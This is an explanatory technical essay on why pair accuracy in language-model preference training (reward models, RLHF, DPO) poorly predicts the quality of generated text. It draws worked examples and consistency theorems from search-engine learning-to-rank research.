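# Why accuracy on preference pairs is a weak guide to the quality of what a language model generates

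## Preference pairs, three kinds of accuracy, and generated quality

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model. Developers adjust a model that already writes fluent text so that people like its answers better. They work from comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a judgment of which answer is better. Many developers track progress by pair accuracy, the share of comparisons in which a model scores the preferred answer higher. But users read new text that the model writes, and a model can get better at ordering existing answers while the answers it writes stay the same or get worse.

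### How a language model assigns probabilities and writes

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer $y$ with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$ is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

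$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi(t_i\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over all possible answers to a prompt. Natural-log probabilities are measured in nats, and a difference of 1 nat means a factor of about 2.7 in probability. Whole answers have tiny probabilities. For example, an answer of fifty tokens with a probability of 0.37 each has a log-probability of about −50, which is a probability of roughly 2 in 10²².

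The model writes by drawing a token at random according to its probabilities, appending it, and repeating until it draws an end-of-answer marker. Developers can lower a setting called "temperature" to concentrate the draws on the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most likely token.

### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser"). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected such pairs on a large scale for its InstructGPT models. The company hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so nine answers give 36. The contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons,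 which limits how much accuracy measured against their judgments can mean.

To turn verdicts into something trainable, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$ and makes the chance of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

$$p^*(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}+e^{r^*(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

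Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. The Bradley-Terry assumption is strong. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, point out that if people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, Bradley-Terry implies that they prefer A to C about 78% of the time, which may not be true of real people.

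A reward model estimates the hidden scores. Developers copy a language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number $r_\phi(x,y)$, and adjust the parameters $\phi$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. Training minimises this smooth loss as a surrogate for the number of misordered pairs, which changes only in jumps and so cannot guide small adjustments. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of zero and keeps falling as the margin grows, even when the pair is already in the right order.

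### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model as a grader. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. With $\theta$ for the policy's parameters, the aim is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

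Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, usually after some training on good example answers. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy moves towards text to which the reference model assigns low probability. The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty for each nat of divergence. Developers include this penalty because a reward model is reliable only on text like its training data, and optimising the policy too far against the reward model's score, known as over-optimisation, makes the policy worse. The penalty also keeps the policy from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

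This objective averages the reward over the policy's own samples. RLHF is therefore on-policy, meaning that each update uses answers generated by the current model.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed both the separate reward model and the sampling. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution for any reward $r$:

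$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and reweights each answer by its exponentiated reward. $Z(x)$ is the sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to one, and nobody can compute it in practice. But the equation also runs backwards, from policy to reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

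Since $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Write $\Delta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the change in an answer's log-probability from the reference model to the policy. Putting the difference in rewards into the reward-model loss then gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

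The implicit reward of an answer is $\beta\,\Delta(y) = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which measures how much more likely training has made that answer. Each update pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down, and pushes hardest on pairs where the rejected answer has the higher implicit reward.

Standard DPO is an offline method, meaning that it trains on a fixed set of answers and the policy generates none during training. DPO's link with RLHF holds at the exact optimum, so we can infer little from it about a policy whose training stopped well short of that optimum.

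### Win rate and its judges

Win rate measures the generated text itself. A judge compares an answer from the policy with an answer from a baseline model $\pi_0$, and the win rate is the probability that the policy's answer comes out ahead:

$$\text{WinRate}(\pi_\theta;\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big[p(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big]$$

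In practice, an evaluator samples a model's answers to a few hundred prompts and counts how many beat the baseline answers. Some evaluators use a fixed set of human-written answers as the baseline.

Zhang and Ranganath prove that win rate is the only measure of a text generator that meets two conditions, up to an increasing function applied to the preference probability inside the average. First, when there is only one prompt, one possible answer from the model and one from the baseline, the measure must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. Second, in all other cases, it must weight prompts and answers by how often they occur. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs fails the second condition because the model may almost never write the answers in the set. The proof takes the judge's preferences as given, so it does not show that any particular judge is a good one.

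Judges also have known faults. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, call human win rate the gold standard but note that it is costly and can depend on who the raters are, so evaluators often use another language model as the judge. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 and checked it against people by comparing DPO with PPO on summaries of forum posts. Human raters gave DPO a win rate of 58%. GPT-4 gave it 47% when asked only which summary was better, but 54%, enough to cross the 50% line, when also asked to consider concision. The simpler wording had led GPT-4 to favour longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Agreement on individual verdicts would not have revealed this problem, because GPT-4 matched the human raters 70% of the time with the simpler wording and 67% with the other, while the raters matched each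 other 65% of the time.

More recent AI judges still prefer longer answers. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, when human annotators called a tie and the AI judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. The same judges also favoured whichever answer came first, on every criterion. Humans show length bias too. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which covers spoken dialogue, put it at 12.9% for human judges and 17.3% for AI judges.

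AI judges can also favour their own output, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls self-preference. This is hard to measure because a model that rates its own answers highly may be right. In one comparison in *Beyond the Surface* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, while the rival model, Llama-3.1-70B, gave them 50.0%. The reference verdicts gave them 54.5%, so Qwen did not overrate its answers in this comparison. Larger models showed less self-preference overall.

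So a win rate always belongs to a particular judge and a particular baseline. It does at least concern text that the policy wrote.

### Three measures called accuracy

Pair accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. Researchers use the term with at least three different scores.

| Measure | Score of an answer | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model accuracy | $r_\phi(x,y)$ | a separate scoring model |
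| Implicit-reward accuracy | $\beta\log\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ | the change from reference model to policy |
| Likelihood accuracy, summed | $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ | the policy |
| Likelihood accuracy, averaged per token | $\dfrac{1}{n}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ | the policy, corrected for length |

Reward benchmarks usually report reward-model accuracy. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 80 models on pairs of answers in which one was better for a checkable reason, such as a bug in the other, and measured how often the better answer scored higher. Random guessing would get 50%. Models trained with DPO have no separate scorer, so the benchmark used their implicit reward, and its leaderboard therefore includes both reward-model accuracy and implicit-reward accuracy.

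Training software routinely reports implicit-reward accuracy. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for an open-source training tool, lists it as "rewards/accuracies". The AI company Thinking Machines calls it just "accuracy" in its guide to DPO.

Chen and colleagues measured likelihood accuracy instead, because a deployed model samples from $\pi_\theta$, not from the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They found that most well-known preference-tuned models scored below 60% on common datasets. The score also depends on whether log-probabilities are summed or averaged. Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open model, scored 42% on one dataset with summed log-probabilities and 54% with averaged ones. Summing penalises long answers, and chosen answers tend to be longer. Averaging removes most of that penalty, but it is unclear how one would sample from a length-corrected distribution, so the averaged figure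 is further from what the model does. Chen and colleagues use likelihood accuracy to study how the training methods work, and do not recommend either version as a measure of quality.

These numbers can be far apart for one model. Lambert and colleagues scored 14 DPO models on the same pairs twice, once by implicit reward and once by the answer's probability alone, without the reference model. Tülu 2 7B's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 61.3%, and Mixtral 8x7B's from 82.2% to 64.2%. All 14 models scored lower overall by probability alone, by between 4.5 and 18 points, although 11 of them scored higher on the reasoning questions.

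That gap matters when a comparison mixes the two measures. *AgenticGen* (2026), which describes a system for generating advertising videos on TikTok, reports average accuracy rising from 50.2% before DPO to 57.4% after it. The first figure is summed likelihood accuracy and the second is implicit-reward accuracy. The switch is understandable, because before training the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and there is no order to check. Still, some of the seven-point gain may come from the change of measure. On RewardBench, accuracy under the two measures differed by more than seven points for 12 of the 14 models.

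Benchmarks can also differ in how many answers they compare. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), "accuracy" mostly means picking the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. *RMGAP* (2026) reports both formats, and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores 70% on pairs but 49% when picking the best of several answers.

### One pair, worked through

In an example with a single preference pair and $\beta=0.1$, the reference model gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one. DPO then trains the policy for a while.

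| | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, trained policy | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | −60 | −62 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Rejected answer | −50 | −58 | −8 | −0.8 |

The chosen answer's implicit reward is 0.6 higher than the rejected answer's, so the pair counts as correct in implicit-reward accuracy. The DPO loss on the pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.44, and a developer watching the logs would see steady progress.

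The trained policy still makes the rejected answer 4 nats more likely than the chosen one, a factor of about 55. The pair is therefore wrong under summed likelihood accuracy, and stays wrong until the loss drops below a threshold that Chen and colleagues derive. If the chosen answer has 80 tokens and the rejected one 50, their average log-likelihoods per token are −0.78 and −1.16, so the pair is correct under likelihood accuracy averaged per token.

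Both answers have also become less likely, the chosen one by a factor of about 7 and the rejected one by a factor of about 3,000. According to Hugging Face's manual, DPO typically widens the margin by making rejected answers less likely rather than by making chosen ones more likely.

The policy will almost certainly write neither answer to this prompt, since even the more likely one has a probability of about 6 in 10²⁶. A judge will see some other answer, and the win rate depends on that one. Its probability is not used to calculate the DPO loss on this pair or any of the accuracies.

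People who train on preference pairs to get better text assume that lowering the loss makes the policy order more pairs correctly, and that a policy that orders more pairs correctly writes better text. These assumptions have to be checked separately, and there is already evidence against the second. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that policies trained offline were better at telling chosen answers from rejected ones than policies trained on their own samples, but worse at writing answers.

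## What search-engine research found about training on pairs

Search-engine researchers met a similar problem in the 2000s. They trained models on pairs of documents, one more relevant to a query than the other, but judged the models by the whole list of search results. A model could order more pairs correctly and still produce a worse list. This is a loss-metric mismatch, which means that lowering the training loss may not improve the measure people use to judge the result.

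### Ranking a given list

Learning to rank is the field that studies how to train such models. Each training example consists of a query, a set of documents, and a relevance grade for each document, which human assessors typically give on a scale from 0 to 4. A scoring function gives each document in the set a number $s_i$ but never adds documents to the set. The number is based on features of the document and the query, and the search engine sorts the documents by it.

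A popular measure of the resulting list is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG):

$$\mathrm{DCG}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{2^{l_i}-1}{\log_2(1+i)},\qquad \mathrm{NDCG}=\frac{\mathrm{DCG}}{\mathrm{DCG}_{\text{ideal}}}$$

Here $l_i$ is the grade of the document at rank $i$. The numerator, or gain, is 15 for a document with grade 4, 1 for grade 1, and 0 for grade 0. The denominator discounts documents further down the list, so a document counts in full at rank 1, 63% at rank 2, 50% at rank 3, and 25% at rank 15. $\mathrm{DCG}_{\text{ideal}}$ is the DCG of the best possible order, so NDCG lies between 0 and 1. Evaluators often count only the top $k$ results and write this as NDCG@$k$.

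The discount is there because users are less likely to look at results further down. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures*, proved that with this logarithmic discount NDCG tends to 1 for every scoring function, good or bad, as the list grows, so a high NDCG on a very long list may mean little by itself. They also proved that, under a smoothness condition, if two scoring functions are substantially different, the same one consistently gets the higher NDCG once the dataset is large enough, so NDCG still works for comparisons.

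Burges, Ragno and Le noted in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* that measures like NDCG depend on the scores only through the order they produce. NDCG therefore changes only in jumps, like the number of misordered pairs, and researchers train on a surrogate loss instead.

### Losses on documents, pairs and lists

Pointwise losses compare each document's score with its own grade, for example through the squared error $\sum_i(l_i-s_i)^2$. Such a loss can be large even when the scores put the documents in the right order. If documents with grades 4 and 0 get scores of 9 and 5, the order is right but the loss is 50.

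Pairwise losses look only at differences between scores. The best-known example is RankNet, from 2005, which minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RankNet}}=\sum_{i,j:\;l_i>l_j}\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big)$$

Each term equals $-\log\sigma(s_i-s_j)$, so this is the reward-model loss from the previous section with documents in place of answers. When a pair is badly misordered, its loss grows roughly in proportion to the gap between the two scores.

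Listwise losses take in the whole list at once. ListNet turns the grades into a probability for each document of belonging in first place, does the same with the scores, and, as Bruch, Wang and colleagues, in *An Analysis of the Softmax Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank*, describe it, measures the cross-entropy between the two distributions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ListNet}}=-\sum_i\frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}\,\log\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

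ListMLE uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to full rankings. One draws the first document with probability proportional to $e^{s}$, removes it, draws the second from the rest in the same way, and so on. The loss is the negative log-probability of drawing the correct order. Writing $(i)$ for the document that belongs at rank $i$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ListMLE}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{s_{(i)}}}{\sum_{k=i}^{n}e^{s_{(k)}}}$$

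With only two documents, this is the RankNet loss. Neither listwise formula contains NDCG's discount. *Top-k Consistency of Learning to Rank Methods* (Xia, Liu and Li, 2009) observed that most listwise methods try to get the whole order right, although the top few positions matter much more in search.

### Fewer wrong pairs and a worse list

*From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) illustrates the mismatch with a drawing of a ranked list that gets worse even though the number of wrongly ordered pairs falls from 13 to 11. A list of 16 documents, two relevant (grade 1) and 14 irrelevant (grade 0), reproduces these counts. It has 2 × 14 = 28 pairs to order. The relevant documents start at ranks 1 and 15, and training moves them to ranks 4 and 10.

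| | Relevant documents at ranks 1 and 15 | Relevant documents at ranks 4 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant documents above the first | 0 | 3 |
| Irrelevant documents above the second | 13 | 8 |
| Wrongly ordered pairs | 13 of 28 | 11 of 28 |
| Pair accuracy | 54% | 61% |
| DCG | 1/log₂2 + 1/log₂16 = 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 | 1/log₂5 + 1/log₂11 = 0.43 + 0.29 = 0.72 |
| NDCG | 1.25 / 1.63 = 0.77 | 0.72 / 1.63 = 0.44 |

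The ideal order puts the relevant documents at ranks 1 and 2, for a DCG of 1 + 0.63 = 1.63. Pair accuracy has risen by seven percentage points, but NDCG has fallen by more than 40%. The top result used to be relevant, and now a user has to get past three irrelevant pages to reach a relevant one.

The training loss can fall too. If the scores at neighbouring ranks differ by 1, RankNet's total loss over the 28 pairs drops from about 92 to about 47, mostly because no relevant document in the second list is as badly misplaced as the one at rank 15 in the first. ListNet's loss also drops, from 7.87 to 7.69, so scoring the whole list at once doesn't by itself prevent the problem.

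Burges's simplest remedy is to keep the pairwise loss but measure NDCG on separate queries during training, and stop when NDCG peaks. He reports that RankNet can work quite well this way. But early stopping can only choose among the models produced while training on the pairwise loss.

### LambdaRank and LambdaLoss

LambdaRank, which Burges, Ragno and Le introduced in 2006, keeps the pairs but weights them. At each step the algorithm sorts the documents by their current scores. For every pair with different grades, it works out how much NDCG would change if those two documents swapped places and all the others stayed where they were. With $r_i$ and $r_j$ for the current ranks,

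$$|\Delta\mathrm{NDCG}_{ij}|=\frac{|2^{l_i}-2^{l_j}|}{\mathrm{DCG}_{\text{ideal}}}\;\left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+r_i)}-\frac{1}{\log_2(1+r_j)}\right|$$

It then multiplies RankNet's gradient for the pair by this number. If document $i$ is the more relevant one, its score gets a push upwards, and the score of document $j$ an equal push downwards, of size

$$\lambda_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,s_i-s_j}}\;|\Delta\mathrm{NDCG}_{ij}|$$

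In the 16-document example, moving from the first list to the second repairs five pairs and breaks three, a net gain of two if all pairs count equally. With LambdaRank's weights, taken from the first list, the five repaired pairs have a total weight of 0.07 and the three broken pairs 0.88. The repaired pairs weigh so little because they all lie between ranks 10 and 15, where swaps hardly affect NDCG.

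The inventors wrote these pushes down directly instead of deriving them from a loss, so it was unclear what LambdaRank was minimising. Yue and Burges (2007) investigated this experimentally in *On Using Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation for IR Measures*. In one such test, which Burges describes, researchers train a model, nudge its parameters in random directions, and check whether NDCG on the training queries falls each time. If it falls in all of 459 directions, they can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of directions would improve it. From such tests, Burges concludes that LambdaRank does optimise NDCG directly, although the tests can show only a local optimum, and much better parameters may exist further away.

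Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The LambdaLoss Framework for Ranking Metric Optimization*, supplied the missing loss. They treat the ranked list as a hidden variable that depends on the scores, and let the probability of each preference depend on the two documents' ranks as well as their scores. LambdaRank then becomes a case of expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between two steps. The first step sorts the documents by their current scores, which fixes the weights. The second holds the weights fixed and minimises

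$$\sum_{i,j:\;l_i>l_j}|\Delta\mathrm{NDCG}_{ij}|\,\log_2\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big)$$

Repeating the two steps leads to a local minimum of the overall loss. That loss is tied to NDCG only loosely. Write $G_i$ for the gain of the document at rank $i$ divided by the ideal DCG, and $D_i=\log_2(1+i)$. Apart from constants, LambdaRank's loss is an upper bound on the right-hand side of

$$\sum_i G_i\Big(1-\frac{1}{D_i}\Big)\;\le\;\sum_i G_i\sum_{j<i}\Big|\frac{1}{D_i}-\frac{1}{D_j}\Big|$$

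The left-hand side is the NDCG lost to discounting. It counts each relevant document's distance from the top once, while the right-hand side adds up the document's distances to every position above it. In the 16-document example, without dividing by the ideal DCG, the left-hand side rises from 0.75 for the first list to 1.28 for the second, and the right-hand side rises from 2.11 to 2.49. Both sides are therefore worse for the second list, but the right-hand side, which is the quantity behind LambdaRank, rises less.

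Wang and colleagues also derived a tighter bound and compared it with LambdaRank's loss on web-search data. Their largest dataset, Microsoft's WEB30K, has about 19,000 training queries with an average of 120 documents each. In the RankLib software library, the tighter loss raised NDCG@5 on test queries from 44.1 to 44.9 on a scale of 0 to 100. In LightGBM, a library that builds more complex models, it lowered NDCG@5 from 50.7 to 50.1. With the settings that suited LambdaRank, the tighter loss reached 98.7 on the training queries, against LambdaRank's 64.2, so it was overfitting badly. A blend of the two losses did best on test queries, at 51.2. A surrogate loss that follows the metric more closely can thus do worse on new queries, because the model also fits more of the noise in the training data.

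In *On Optimizing Top-𝐾 Metrics for Neural Ranking Models*, Jagerman, Qin and colleagues (2022), several of whom worked on the original, called this work's treatment of the cut-off metric NDCG@$k$ an unsound heuristic and derived new losses for the metric.

### What the consistency theorems show

Overfitting comes from having too little data, but theorists have also asked whether minimising a surrogate loss would lead to the best ranking if data were unlimited. They call a surrogate loss consistent with a metric if, for every sequence of scoring functions whose expected loss approaches its minimum, the expected metric approaches its best value. With an inconsistent loss, a developer can end up with a suboptimal ranking however much data they collect.

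One might expect a pairwise loss to be consistent at least with pairwise disagreement, the weighted count of wrongly ordered pairs. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013), in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, proved that common pairwise losses are not. They first show that finding the scores with the least expected disagreement is NP-hard, so no loss that one can minimise efficiently is consistent in general unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. That difficulty could be due to contradictory judgments, such as a majority for A over B, for B over C, and for C over A. So they also consider a low-noise case without such cycles, in which the net preference for A over C is at least as large as the net preferences for A over B and B over C added together. Even there, every loss that adds up a convex function of the score differences, with weights that depend on the preferences, is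 inconsistent. RankNet's loss has this form. (A convex function curves upwards or runs straight, so any local minimum is also a global one, which makes training much easier.)

For example, suppose 110 people each compare two of three documents. A beats C by 55 votes to 45, B beats C by 5 to 0, and A beats B by 3 to 2. These votes meet the low-noise condition, since A's net lead over C (10) exceeds the sum of A's lead over B (1) and B's lead over C (5). Every majority supports the order A, B, C, which contradicts 47 votes, fewer than any other order. But the scores that minimise RankNet's loss are about 0.26 for A, 0.98 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first. The 5–0 vote pulls B well above C, the 55–45 vote keeps A near C, and the five votes between A and B are too few to outweigh this. RankNet fits the sizes of the margins, while pairwise disagreement depends only on their direction. If the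 votes had followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, RankNet would have found the right order, but no Bradley-Terry scores fit all three of these results.

In *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking*, Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari extended the result to every convex loss on document scores, pairwise or not. No such loss is consistent with pairwise disagreement. These losses are also inconsistent with average precision, which averages the share of relevant results down to each relevant document, and with expected reciprocal rank, which models a user who reads down the list and stops at the first satisfying result.

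In one of their examples, also with three documents, three quarters of judges say only that C is better than A, and the other quarter rank the documents A-B-C. The orders B-C-A and C-A-B tie for best, each with an average of 0.5 wrong pairs per judge. If each document gets 3, 2 or 1 points for its place in each of these two orders, averaging the points gives the order C-B-A, which has an average of 0.75 wrong pairs. A convex loss cannot be higher at the midpoint between two sets of scores than at both of them, so if the scores for both good orders minimize the loss, the averaged scores for this worse order do too. The full proof shows that no other choice of scores avoids the problem.

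The difficulty comes from giving each document a single score and sorting by it. Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014), in *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices*, show that convex losses can be consistent with pairwise disagreement and average precision if the model outputs more numbers than there are documents. But the number of outputs needed grows at least with the square of the number of documents.

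NDCG has no such problem. If the grades are uncertain, the best order for NDCG is simply the order of each document's expected gain, after dividing by the ideal DCG. Several convex losses recover that order. One, of a type that Duchi and colleagues discuss, is

$$\sum_{j}\frac{2^{l_j}-1}{\mathrm{DCG}_{\text{ideal}}}\;\sum_{k}\log\big(1+e^{-(s_j-s_k)}\big)$$

This is still a sum over pairs. Unlike RankNet, it weights each comparison by the gain of the document it pushes up, and it needs a grade for every document. Duchi and colleagues stress that such grades are expensive to collect and hard to trust, and that people are better at comparing two items than at assigning numbers to many. They propose combining many people's partial judgments into a fuller picture of each query before computing the loss.

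Even a pointwise loss can be consistent with NDCG. Calauzènes and Usunier, in *On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility*, proved that whenever any convex loss is consistent with a ranking metric, squared-error regression on a suitable target is too. For NDCG, the target is the gain divided by the ideal DCG. Ravikumar, Tewari and Yang (2011), in *On NDCG Consistency of Listwise Ranking Methods*, found that several common listwise losses are inconsistent with NDCG, and that consistent versions ranked real data better.

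A single pattern of judgments on which a loss goes wrong is enough to prove it inconsistent. The theorems do not establish how common such patterns are, so they do not show that pairwise training fails in practice. In *Statistical Consistency of Ranking Methods in A Rank-Differentiable Probability Space*, Lan, Guo and colleagues replied to an earlier version of Duchi and colleagues' result by changing the assumption about the data. They assume that whenever one document belongs above another, any set of grades that grades it higher is at least as probable as the same set with those two grades swapped. Under this assumption, RankNet and similar methods are consistent with pairwise disagreement. They also point to an experiment in which a pairwise loss beat a consistent one on NDCG. They argue that their assumption is no stronger than the low-noise condition, but nobody knows which assumption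 real search data satisfy.

### Training on the metric used for judgement

The work on LambdaRank suggests training a model on the same metric that will be used to evaluate it. Li, Urbano and Hanjalic (2021), in *New Insights into Metric Optimization for Ranking-based Recommendation*, tested this idea on recommender systems, which rank items such as products or articles for each user. They used four datasets with between 2,465 and 20,531 users, and built losses from four metrics: reciprocal rank (1 divided by the rank of the first relevant item), average precision, NDCG, and rank-biased precision. Rank-biased precision assumes that a user moves on to the next item with a fixed probability $p$. With $p=0.8$, an item at rank 10 counts for 13% as much as one at rank 1, and with $p=0.95$ it counts for 63% as much. They trained models with both LambdaRank-style and listwise versions of the losses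 and scored every model on all the metrics.

Models trained on reciprocal rank did worst, even when evaluated by reciprocal rank. Li and colleagues explain that this metric uses only the first relevant item in each list, so training on it ignores most of the data. Among the LambdaRank-style models, training on rank-biased precision with $p=0.95$ gave the best results on average on every metric, including rank-biased precision with $p=0.8$, which depends mainly on the top of the list. Losses based on NDCG and average precision were usually close behind, and the ordering varied between datasets. Li and colleagues invented the losses based on rank-biased precision, so independent confirmation would be useful, but they cite earlier work in which training on NDCG over the whole list gave a better NDCG@10 than training on NDCG@10.

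The best training objective may therefore put somewhat less weight on the top of the ranking than the metric used to evaluate the model. That still doesn't support counting all pairs equally, as RankNet does. When Wang and colleagues compared the standard methods in RankLib, LambdaRank with decision trees outperformed all the others, including RankNet. The loss was not the only difference between those two, however, because RankNet uses a neural network.

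### From ordering documents to writing answers

*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) applies these ideas to language models, treating the prompt as the query and the answers as documents, and tries listwise losses on them. The comparison suits reward models well. If a developer samples 16 answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, the reward model is ordering a given list, just as in the 16-document example. A reward model with 61% pair accuracy can therefore pick a bad answer where one with 54% picks a good one.

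The comparison suits a policy less well, because a search engine uses only the order of its scores, while a policy's log-probabilities also determine how often it writes each answer. A policy writes a good answer 2.7 times as often as a bad one if the good answer leads by 1 nat, and about 22,000 times as often if it leads by 10 nats, but NDCG is the same in both cases.

A search engine also cannot return a document from outside its set, whereas a policy can write anything. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²³⁵ possible answers of 50 tokens. A policy could rank 16 graded answers perfectly, with an NDCG of 1, while giving them a combined probability of one in a million. It would then almost always write some other answer, as in the earlier example with a single pair. The consistency theorems assume that the loss and the metric concern the same list, so they don't guarantee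 the quality of that other answer, even for a loss that is consistent with NDCG.

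## Why a falling pair loss need not produce a correct ranking

Whether a lower DPO loss means a better ordering depends on how we score the answers. If we use the implicit reward, a pair is correctly ordered exactly when its loss is below 0.693, the value at a margin of zero. Every wrongly ordered pair adds at least 0.693 to the total loss, so the share of such pairs cannot exceed the average loss divided by 0.693. An average loss of 0.07 guarantees an implicit-reward accuracy of about 90%, but an average of 0.5 guarantees only 28%.

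Likelihood accuracy has no fixed loss threshold. The loss below which the model ranks a pair correctly depends on the reference model, and for some pairs it is close to zero.

### The loss at which a pair flips

Chen and colleagues derived the threshold. Write $\ell_{\text{ref}}(y)$ and $\ell_\theta(y)$ for an answer's log-probability under the reference model and under the policy. Two differences then describe a pair:

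$$c=\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_l)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_w),\qquad m=\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_\theta(y_l)$$

The first, $c$, is the reference model's error in nats, and is positive when that model favours the rejected answer. The second, $m$, is positive when the policy favours the chosen answer. Rearranging the DPO loss on the pair gives $-\log\sigma(\beta(m+c))$, which falls steadily as $m$ rises. At $m=0$ the policy gives both answers the same probability and the loss equals $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. So the policy ranks the pair correctly by summed likelihood if and only if

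$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\le-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the thresholds are:

| Reference error $c$ | How much likelier the reference model makes the rejected answer | Loss needed for a correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | equally likely | 0.693 |
| 10 nats | about 22,000 times | 0.313 |
| 50 nats | about 5 × 10²¹ times | 0.007 |

In the single-pair example from the background section, the reference model gave the rejected answer a log-probability 10 nats higher than the chosen one. Training moved this difference 6 nats towards the chosen answer, which lowered the loss from 0.69 to 0.44. The rejected answer is still 4 nats ahead, so the model still ranks the pair incorrectly. The ranking becomes correct only when the loss falls below 0.313.

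The average loss over a dataset can fall without correcting any of the model's rankings. Suppose the reference model favours the chosen answer by 10 nats in half the pairs and the rejected answer by 10 nats in the other half, and training shifts every pair 9 nats towards the chosen answer. The average loss falls from 0.693 to 0.341 and implicit-reward accuracy reaches 100%, but likelihood accuracy stays at 50%.

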